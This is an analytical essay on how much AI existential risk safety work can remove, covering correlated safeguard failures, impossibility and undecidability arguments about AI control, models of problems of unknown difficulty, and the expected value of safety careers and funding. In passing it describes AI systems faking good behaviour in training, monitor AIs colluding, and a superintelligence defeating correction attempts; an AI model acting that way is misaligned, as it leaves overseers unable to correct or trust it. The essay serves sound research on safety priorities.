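Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In the hard world, companies are racing, AI is difficult to understand, and each of the four layers has an 80% chance of failing. In the easy world, each has a 20% chance. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%, in the hard world and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, in the easy one, which averages to 20.6%. If she instead multiplied each layer's overall 50% chance of failing, she would get 6.25%,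 less than a third of the correct figure, because she would be ignoring that each failure makes the hard world more likely. Given that the earlier layers have failed, the successive chances of failure are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%.

Nearly all of that 20.6% comes from the hard world. If unlimited effort could perfect every layer in the easy world but change nothing in the hard one, it would remove 0.08 percentage points, so the removable share would be about 0.4%. If effort could instead turn the hard world into the easy one, perhaps by ending the race, the removable share would be over 99%. The estimate therefore depends more on whether anyone can remove the shared cause of the safeguards' failures than on how good each safeguard is.

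In the same example, adding a fifth layer with the same weaknesses as the others would lower the risk from 20.6% to 16.4%. A layer that works only 30% of the time, but equally often in both worlds, would lower it to 14.4%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail for unusual reasons, even if they fail more often.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, including sudden jumps in ability, collusion between AI systems, and systems that learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor are the easiest to adopt, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues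 no goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can solve. Both carry a high safety tax, so Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will adopt them. If they are right, competition is an obstacle to alignment as well as to bans.

Their comparison rests on theoretical judgments they call exploratory, but it suggests a cheaper combination of AI debate and representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's gaps, though nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art system. Failures can also offset one another, since an early alignment failure might cause an accident that leads to a ban.

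Layers help because any one of them can be enough, but a plan in which every step has to work fails if a single step does. Suppose a company intends to align an early AI system that does research, have it solve the alignment of stronger systems, and persuade rivals to wait for the results. If the plan requires eight conditions, each with an independent 90% chance of holding, it has a 43% chance of success. Three independent plans with a 50% chance each would give an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds.

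If the eight conditions hold or fail together, the long plan's chance of success rises to 90%. But if the three alternative plans succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works drops to 50%. A backup that relies on the same assumption as the original plan therefore adds little. For example, a company might use one AI system to watch another, but if both had the same kind of training, they could share a flaw or collude.

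### What the impossibility arguments establish

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, however many safeguards they use. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes her to the gym, because it has decided that she would benefit from a workout. His argument then runs:

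1. Every kind of control is explicit, delegated or something in between.
2. Explicit control can never be complete, because an AI that receives the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not.
3. Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so people are not in control, and its values may lead it to do things they would consider harmful.
4. Anything in between trades some safety for some control and guarantees neither.
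5. Where human survival is at stake, partial safety is not enough.
6. So the control problem has no solution.

Step 2 is correct, but the failure it describes is almost harmless. A perfectly loyal butler couldn't obey that order either, and nobody would be in danger. Step 3 shows a loss of control, but Yampolskiy accepts that this need not mean an existential catastrophe. The first four steps support at most the narrower claim that nobody can have both control and safety with 100% certainty. He also allows that a system that balanced the two could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

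Step 5 treats anything short of a guarantee as no solution, which is a poor standard for deciding how much effort to make. Work that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 2% would be immensely valuable without guaranteeing anything. Yampolskiy's argument implies that the share of the risk that can be removed is below 100% as long as people build advanced AI, but not how far below.

He also reproduces the argument that even if a developer proves a system is safe, somebody could copy it, remove the safeguards and release the altered version. This leaves open whether safe systems are possible, but it does mean that one safe design won't protect the world if other people can still build unsafe ones.

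Proofs from computer science are more rigorous, but they too establish less than their titles suggest. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem, a classic result about the limits of programs that analyze other programs, to show that no checker can correctly report, for every possible AI, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, misbehaving if it passes and behaving well if it fails. The checker would therefore be wrong about that AI.

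The theorem rules out a single method for checking the safety of every program. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from using only programs designed to come with a proof. Melo and colleagues describe a simple design of this kind, in which a developer takes a model that is certain to finish running, passes its output to a judge program, and replaces anything the judge rejects with an approved default. The combined system always satisfies the judge. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people value. The guarantee can also fail if someone runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end.

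Real computers have finite memory, so the logical obstacle does not apply to them, but a practical one remains. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a checker could in principle determine whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case the computation would be intractable. Testing every possible 300-bit input, about 40 letters of text, would take more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe.

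Großmann (2026) acknowledges in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that worst-case results of this kind don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but thinks they do limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify AI for open-ended use. That is a serious limitation, because the most useful systems are those that people can give almost any task. But developers who can't prove that such a system is safe may still be able to gather good evidence that it probably is.

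Proving that safe AI is impossible would require ruling out every design that anyone could ever invent. Yudkowsky made this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishing a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also quoted by Yampolskiy, thinks early failures are weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. He thinks even a proof of impossibility might help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier to agree not to. Yampolskiy replies that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it, and that nobody has done so for AI control. Growiec and Prettner leave the matter open and expect the answer to depend greatly on how much people invest in safety research now. Investment may well affect what people manage to build in time,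 though it can't change a mathematical limit.

### How much of the risk is removable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that current methods will fail but that governments can still avert disaster. Their institute's document *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. It argues that developers train a modern AI until its behaviour looks right instead of writing goals into it, and that a network can learn to behave well in training without acquiring the intended goals. With a superintelligence, developers might not get a second try. The institute still expects safe designs to be possible in principle. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure.

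On this view, most of the risk can be removed, but only if people first stop the race. If a lasting halt would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, it would remove 89% of the risk, even if technical work at the present pace would remove almost none. Vinge thought a halt was impossible. That leaves only his hope of choosing good starting conditions, which would remove much less of the risk. Someone deciding between these views mostly needs to judge whether a ban would hold, rather than settle the technical questions.

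Großmann objects to the institute's call to stop AI development until alignment is solved, because the institute treats alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. He argues that values change, partly because of AI systems, and that individually safe systems can do harm when they interact. If he is right, a halt could postpone the danger, but some of the risk would return when development resumed.

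Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They point out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which parents and teachers cannot do with a child's brain. Developers can also test a model in thousands of invented situations and retrain it whenever it misbehaves. Belrose and Pope expect models to learn human values early, because those values are fairly simple and appear throughout the training data. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had similarly argued that designers are free to choose an artificial agent's structure and goals, and that they need only one approach that works. He put the chance of achieving alignment, in a narrow sense, at 80 to 90%.

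The main reply, given in *The Problem*, is that developers can have access to a network's numbers without understanding them. Training rewards the behaviour that developers can observe, so the disagreement is about whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. Dung and Mai found that six of the seven techniques they examined depend on good behaviour carrying over.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. On that estimate, extra safety work could reduce the risk by at most about one percentage point. The work might also make less difference than it appears to. Dung and Mai note that training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer, so companies have a reason to pay for it even without donors.

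The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place their confidence in institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect people to trust a system with important roles only after it has worked reliably in minor ones, which would give people many chances to notice faults. They would rely on audits, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can access, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and other threats.

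*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar argument, which it calls "Checkpoints for Intervention". Its summary of the case for existential risk contains the possible answer that a superintelligent system could anticipate and defeat people's attempts to correct it. Checkpoints would then help only if people caught the problem before the system became that capable. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that ability is not the same as power, and that people decide how much power to give a system. That reply is weaker if a system can gain access that nobody gave it.

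If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary institutions will remove much of the danger as AI spreads, and further work on resilience can remove some of what is left. They don't give a probability, so no one can calculate how much. They also oppose confining advanced AI to a few developers, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. On this view, some of the restrictions that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to remove most of the risk would increase it.

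## Estimating a problem's difficulty before it is solved

Even if there is a way to reach a safe outcome, people may not finish the work in time, and an estimate of how much work it needs could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A charity can work out roughly what it will cost to give every child a laptop, but nobody can do the same for building an economical fusion reactor or describing human values concretely. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the chance of solving such problems.

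### A threshold somewhere on a long scale

The method applies to one-off problems, which stay solved once solved. It assumes that each problem has a threshold, *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the whole problem. Nobody knows *D* in advance, so the chance of success rises gradually with spending.

Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems whose difficulty is unknown even to an order of magnitude. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*. Someone that uncertain should have a wide, fairly smooth probability curve when difficulty is plotted on a logarithmic scale. He approximates it with a flat box between *x*, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and *y*, the most that could be needed. This is a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the possible difficulty is equally likely to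 contain the true value. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is the fraction of the box they have covered:

chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years and at most 10 million. That range contains four tenfold steps, each with a 25% chance of containing *D*, so it passes the test. The first 10,000 researcher-years cover one step, so they have a 25% chance of success.

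If they fail, *D* must be greater than 10,000, and the estimate has to change. The new chance of success from one more unit of effort follows in three steps:

1. Before any work began, the chance that *D* was greater than *z* was ln(*y*/*z*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).
2. The chance that the unit of effort just after *z* would be the decisive one was 1 ÷ (*z* · ln(*y*/*x*)), the slope of the success curve at *z*.
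3. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the chance of success from that unit once everything before it has failed, which is 1 ÷ (*z* · ln(*y*/*z*)).

With *z* at 10,000 and *y* at 10 million, ln(*y*/*z*) is about 6.9, so one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of solving the problem. Doubling the total by adding another 10,000 researcher-years has a chance of ln 2 ÷ 6.9, or 10%. Multiplying the chance from a single year by 10,000 would overstate this at 14.5%, because each year covers less of the logarithmic scale than the one before.

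People often know more than this. Researchers may see that no solution will arrive this year, in which case the chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem is close to zero. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters little in practice, because work done now can also bring forward a solution that arrives much later.

### The shape of the upper end

The box has an abrupt upper edge, but someone with no idea of a problem's scale has no reason to put an edge anywhere. They should start from a distribution that looks the same whether difficulty is measured in hours or centuries, which leads to a power law. After *z* units of failed effort, this becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved after *w* units in total is (*z*/*w*)^α. The chance that one more unit solves it is then α/*z*. Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed this model for the difficulty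 of building general-purpose AI.

Both versions contain 1/*z*, so an extra researcher-year is roughly half as likely to solve the problem once total effort has doubled. Setting α to 0.145 in the Pareto model reproduces the example's 1 in 69,000 chance and gives the next doubling of effort a 9.5% chance of success, compared with 10% in the box model. The models differ more at higher levels of effort: after 10 million researcher-years, the problem is certain to be solved in the box model but still has a 37% chance of being unsolved in the Pareto model.

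Cotton-Barratt finds it easier to form a view about *y* than about α, though he suggests that the record of solved problems could help with α. That record leaves out unsolved problems, so it would tend to make new problems look easier than they are.

Neither version allows for a problem that has no solution. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that making advanced AI safe is impossible, and spreads the other 80% across the same box. The first 10,000 researcher-years are certain to fail if the problem is impossible and have a 75% chance of failing if it isn't, so their overall chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. If they do fail, the probability of impossibility rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%, and the next doubling has a 7.5% chance of success.

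| Researcher-years spent without success | Probability that the problem is impossible | Chance that the next doubling solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 15.1% |

As failures accumulate, the forecaster grows more doubtful that a solution exists, yet gives the next doubling of spending a higher chance of success. That chance rises because the box has an upper edge, so the range in which a solution could still lie keeps shrinking. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success from each doubling would fall as failures accumulated. A forecaster should therefore distrust the box model as spending approaches *y*.

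### Which errors matter most

A large error in *y* has little effect on the estimate when *y* is far above the amount of work already done. If the upper limit in the example were a billion researcher-years instead of 10 million, the next doubling would have a 6% chance of success instead of 10%.

Cotton-Barratt used this property in a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), to give tractability a formula:

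tractability = θ · *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the probability that people will have solved the problem by the time they have spent *y*, and θ corrects for whether success is plausible at the present stage. Dividing the result by *z* gives the chance of success from one more unit of effort, so 1/*z* corresponds to neglectedness in the three-factor comparison of causes.

He tried a simplified version on nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar was worth about $22, mostly because it would bring the solution forward. If the same chance required ten thousand times the spending so far, each extra dollar would still be worth about $11.

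The other two terms, *p* and θ, can be close to zero because no logarithm limits how much they vary. For a perpetual motion machine, *p* is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but nobody could do it soon, so θ is close to zero. The deepest disagreements about AI safety concern *p* or θ. Yampolskiy's impossibility argument is a claim about *p*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's remark that it sees no promising approach is closer to a claim about θ.

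### Problems that do not fit the box

Some problems are known to need a minimum amount of work. Suppose that any method of making AI safe, once found, needs another 20,000 researcher-years of routine testing and installation. After 10,000 researcher-years of unsuccessful research, doubling the total to 20,000 could not finish the job. The chance of success would reach 10% only when the total reached 40,000, enough for 20,000 of research and 20,000 of routine work. A known but laborious solution sets a maximum instead. If people are sure that a slow method would work after 100,000 researcher-years, all the probability above that figure moves down to it, and the chance of success jumps when the total reaches 100,000.

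Because of the threshold, the model also assigns no value to partial success, even though a monitoring system that catches half of all dangerous behaviour might prevent many catastrophes.

Other problems have several parts that all have to be solved. If safety depends on three independent problems, each with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of work on it, the chance of solving all three is 0.1%. Progress on some of the parts can also be misleading. Cotton-Barratt points out that one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, so a team that has answered nine questions out of ten could still have almost all of its work left to do.

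The hardest case for AI safety is one in which nobody could recognise a solution. The calculation after 10,000 researcher-years assumes that people would have noticed one. If they couldn't have, the lack of a confirmed solution is no evidence that the problem is hard. The chance that an adequate method already exists would then stay at 25%, and doubling the effort would raise it by 7.5 percentage points. Developers would still not know whether they had such a method, and might rely on one that only seemed to work.

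### Returns across a whole field

A field such as medicine contains many problems, so its progress need not depend on a single threshold. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of the total resources spent on a field adds about the same benefit. He meant it as a first approximation over a limited range.

The reasoning for a whole field resembles that for a single problem. Suppose the field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in difficulty covers about as many problems as the one before and yields about the same benefit, but takes ten times the resources.

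Researchers rarely know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also simulated a field in which they work on every problem at once. The field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the benefit of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas the law predicts 2. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The benefit fell more slowly than the law predicts because researchers concentrate on fewer problems as they solve the rest. He suspects that the simulation exaggerates this effect, since new questions usually emerge as real fields grow.

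If the law holds and a field's resources grow exponentially, its results should grow in a straight line. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt came across Rescher's work only after deriving the law himself, so it offers some independent support. He gives three further examples:

- The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line with time, while spending on drug development has grown exponentially.
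- In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the cost of a product by a fixed percentage.
- People's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of what they consume.

None of these examples is a strong test. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the drug figures may have causes other than a shortage of easy discoveries. The law predicts the manufacturing pattern only with extra assumptions about how firms learn and how their improvements combine. The quality-of-life example has little to do with research. Cotton-Barratt also picked the examples because they seemed to fit, and asked readers for others and for cases where the law should fail.

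One study Cotton-Barratt cites suggests that the logarithmic law fails in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic relationship between the number of first-rate contributors and the total number of contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relationship in new ones. Under a square-root law, raising resources from 100 to 200 units lifts output from 10 to 14.1, and raising them from 200 to 400 lifts it to 20, so the second doubling adds more than the first. AI safety is a young field, and if it follows the square-root pattern, the logarithmic law understates what further doublings would achieve. However, Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good measure of progress.

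The law also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, because the field's returns jump when somebody makes it. The threshold model therefore better suits the view that AI safety has a single core problem, while the law suits the view that safety comes from many partial safeguards, provided they don't all share the same weakness.

### Three scenarios for alignment

An estimate that starts from ignorance can be refined with the opinions of people who work on alignment. The AI company Anthropic described three scenarios in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers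 must not build it.

These scenarios divide the prior into parts that existing work already covers, that further work might cover, and that no safety technique can reach. Suppose a forecaster gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, and uses a box from 10,000 to 10 million researcher-years for the middle scenario. The next doubling covers 10% of that box, which adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. A more pessimistic forecaster who uses the same box but gives the scenarios 10%, 50% and 40% also gets 5 points, because the value of the next doubling depends only on the middle scenario.

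Anthropic likewise expects its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, it thinks research could still produce convincing evidence that safety techniques fail, which might persuade governments to stop development. But it also thinks the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, and that researchers can't make much progress on them without access to such systems. If the pessimistic scenario is true, gathering that evidence may therefore require working with systems that are close to being dangerous.

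Anthropic published no probabilities for the three scenarios. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so researchers might, again, be unable to tell whether they had succeeded.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a finer scale of difficulty in 2023 with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

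*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) assigns person-years to these marks. The figures are rough estimates that its author obtained from AI models.

| Undertaking | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry from 1903 to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 so far |
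| AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 so far |

The essay concludes that alignment probably needs more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. If AI safety has used 10,000 person-years, near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, and *D* lies between 20,000 and 3.5 million, the next doubling of work has no chance of success and the one after it has a 13% chance. The essay also guesses that the work is 10% to 20% complete. If that refers to effort, *D* lies between 50,000 and 100,000, so the next two doublings would fail, but success would be certain by 100,000 person-years. Under the box that ran from 1,000 to 10 million, each of those two doublings had a 10% chance. A more confident estimate of difficulty can thus make the next stage of work look useless by itself, even though the solution requires it.

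The comparisons are less reliable than they look in the table. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the steam-engine total, but inspection is a known, repeated task, whereas Cotton-Barratt's method covers one-off discoveries. The AI models also gave different estimates of the effort that has gone into AI safety, and the author found no clear reason for the differences.

Person-years also don't put Olah's marks in order. Based on a guess about how far mathematicians have got, P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, roughly the same as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. Unlike the other two, it seems to need a new idea that few people are equipped to look for, so hiring thousands more researchers might not help. If alignment is like that, most past safety work may have been irrelevant to the central problem. If only 500 of the 10,000 person-years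 were relevant, that would be less than *x* in the original box, and the lack of a solution would be almost no evidence about how hard the problem is.

People who know the same systems well can still disagree about how hard the problem is. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that removing easily detected bad behaviour is at most a steam-engine problem. He thinks the whole task could still be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have so far met only its easier versions, in which they can read a model's work and see what went wrong. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he says people need only reach a nearer target, an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

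Leike's proposal lowers *D* for human researchers by handing the rest of the work to machines. Hubinger also favours automating the research, but he warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race might leave it too little time to finish. If people have to solve those problems first, *D* for them would be much closer to its original value.

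### A ladder of techniques

Sammy Martin's scale, in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), classifies the possibilities by the least advanced technique that would be enough.

| Level | What would be enough to align a very powerful system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without reckless or harmful goals |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, then feedback from AI systems as well |
| 4–5 | AI help with supervising tasks that people can't judge alone, then AI research into better supervision |
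| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a system's internal workings for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments are no longer safe or informative |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

The levels are ranked by difficulty but not evenly spaced, so level 8 isn't twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The order is also uncertain, since he allows that methods for inspecting a system's internal workings could be easier to develop than the supervision methods ranked below them.

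A forecaster who uses the scale will usually have a prior that gives some difficulty levels more probability than others. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, sketches four examples. One, which it associates with many AI companies, puts most of the probability on the lower levels and a little on extreme difficulty. Another is spread widely, a third is concentrated near the top, and the last has two peaks. With two peaks, work beyond the first adds little to the chance of success until it approaches the second.

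To turn any of these curves into a chance of success per researcher-year, a forecaster also needs to know how much work each level would take, which neither article estimates. According to the follow-up, the work required is likely to rise steeply from one level to the next. Suppose a forecaster thinks the next two levels each have a 10% chance of being the one that is enough, but the first would take 20,000 researcher-years and the second 400,000. A year spent on the first would then add twenty times as much to the chance of success as a year spent on the second.

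The follow-up also describes how safety work could make catastrophe more likely, which neither the box nor the Pareto model allows. Better training on human feedback makes AI systems more useful and better behaved on the surface. If the technique isn't enough for very powerful systems, improving it could speed up their development and hide their faults. Suppose such a project would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if human feedback is enough, and raise it by 1 point if it isn't. The project would then reduce the expected risk only if the chance that human feedback is enough is greater than one in three.

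## What an extra researcher, dollar or month changes

Researchers could work out how to make AI safe and still fail to prevent a catastrophe if they finish after the dangerous systems arrive. Finishing a month sooner prevents a catastrophe only if they would otherwise have been less than a month too late. With fusion power, finishing a month sooner gives people an extra month of cheap energy, whenever it starts.

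Suppose a forecaster thinks the solution could arrive at any time from ten years before the first dangerous system to ten years after it, with every month equally likely. Bringing the solution forward by a month has a 1 in 240 chance of making it arrive in time when it otherwise would not, and so does delaying the dangerous system by a month. If she expects the solution to come either decades early or decades late, a month has almost no chance of making that difference.

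The two dates may also move together. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, which introduces an online calculator, treats progress on AI and on safety as independent. It calls this assumption "vastly inaccurate" because advanced AI could speed up safety work.

The work also has to be additional, so a method that a company would have developed by the same date for commercial reasons does not count.

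### The chance that one career is decisive

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and a co-author built a calculator for the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford research group. It estimates the chance that one person who joins the AI safety community will avert an existential catastrophe. Users enter three numbers, which the authors thought were easier to judge than the final answer:

1. the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
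2. the share of the bad outcomes that people would avert if the safety community were twice as large
3. the size of the community by the time potentially dangerous systems exist

The calculator multiplies the risk by the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert, then divides by the size of the community. If the risk is 10%, doubling the community averts 5% of the bad outcomes, and the community will have 10,000 members, then another 10,000 people would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. Each of them would have a 1 in 2 million chance of averting a bad outcome.

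Cotton-Barratt and his co-author expected such answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. They noted that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and that together these people may have a lot of influence over the future, so someone whose chance of averting a catastrophe is much worse than 1 in 10 billion could probably find a better use for her share. The chance in the example is 5,000 times better than 1 in 10 billion, but that threshold is a low standard for a talented person with other good options.

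The 10,000 extra people in the example add much less than the first 10,000 did. Suppose each doubling of the community removes 5% of the remaining risk, starting from 100 people. Growing to 10,000 takes 6.6 doublings and lowers the risk from 14.1% to 10%. That is an average reduction of 1 in 240,000 for each person who joined, about eight times the calculator's figure for the next 10,000. Returns also diminish within a doubling, so the very next person does a little better than those who follow. If each doubling removes a fraction *r* of the risk *R*, the next person's chance in a community of *N* is

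*R* × −ln(1 − *r*) ÷ (*N* · ln 2)

or about 1 in 1.4 million in the example.

This also applies to someone who joins while the field is still small. She may solve an easy problem, but someone who joined later would have solved it before the deadline and now works on a harder one instead. By the deadline, she has added only the hardest piece of work the field had time for. This is why the calculator uses the community's eventual size instead of its present one.

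The calculation also assumes that her joining makes the community one person larger. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), written by a first-year university student choosing a career, counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional and calls the figure a judgment call. Applying that 30% to the example lowers the chance to 1 in 6.7 million. In support, it notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers at work is growing only 1.25-fold. Those growth rates could just as well support a lower percentage, because an applicant who withdraws is easy to replace when many compete for few places.

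### How many people and how much money

The calculator's 10,000 is a guess about the field's future size. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people, about 600 of them in technical work. The technical side was growing at about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would reach about 5,000 people by 2033 and 19,000 by 2040. With the other inputs unchanged, a career would have a 1 in 1 million chance of being decisive if dangerous systems arrived in 2033, and a 1 in 3.8 million chance if they arrived in 2040.

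The count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many people in universities and companies. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at several thousand, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-compiled wiki page.

Company figures are no more reliable. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their estimated 11,000 or more employees. Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn profiles and defined safety work broadly, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own. Anthropic added that safety is part of the work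 of all its key teams.

A wider definition of the field does not by itself make an extra researcher less valuable. Doubling a community of 5,000 should avert more risk than doubling one of 1,100, so a user who enters the larger size should also enter a larger effect from doubling. Otherwise, the estimate will understate the value of an extra researcher.

Money is harder to track. Longterm Wiki, another machine-compiled source, puts philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, and says training programmes spend $5,000 to $40,000 for each person they bring into the field. At that cost, $1 million would bring in 25 to 200 people. If each had a 1 in 2 million chance of being decisive, the risk would fall by between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points.

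That figure makes training look like a bargain, mainly because it leaves out salaries. A researcher who earns $150,000 a year for ten years costs $1.5 million. A donor who had to pay for both the training and the salary would get about 0.00003 percentage points for $1 million. The figure without salaries applies only if someone else will pay the new researcher and would not otherwise have hired anyone.

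The effect of an extra dollar also depends on the country where it is spent. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work in China has almost no money, while new American philanthropy may soon enlarge the Western field. If each doubling of a field's budget has a similar effect, an extra dollar should achieve more in China. But China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under Communist Party leadership, and donors struggle to fund independent organisations.

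Much of the Western funding for AI safety depends on the AI industry itself. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of funds, and suspects that other large donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. If the companies' value collapsed, safety budgets would probably shrink. One person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because funding would be less useful in such a world. That would be true if the crash also delayed dangerous AI systems, but less so if it did not.

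### Work that is worth more early or late

The calculator counts people but doesn't account for when they work. Its authors acknowledged that this leaves out early research that shapes a whole field, and problems whose parts people can't solve in parallel. One author guessed that these omissions changed the answer by less than a factor of ten, because anything that enlarges the eventual research community usually enlarges it in earlier years too.

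In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord gave a reason to wait before working on a distant danger: people are "nearsighted" about the future. They may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought that specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

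Other kinds of work are more valuable if people do them early. A field is easier to redirect before it has trained hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. Recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on recruitment early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended building up the field first and leaving most of the specific research until later.

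Readers of the essay objected that a field that had produced no research would attract people who like talking about research, and that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning does not. Ord had already allowed for some early research because it helps people choose a direction and attracts newcomers.

Ord was least sure about work that has to happen in sequence. If a solution needs three stages, and each takes two years however many people work on it, then extra staff can't finish it in five years. The work would have to start a year earlier. In the business examples he found, this effect lasted a couple of years at most, but he did not know how far ahead safety research had to begin.

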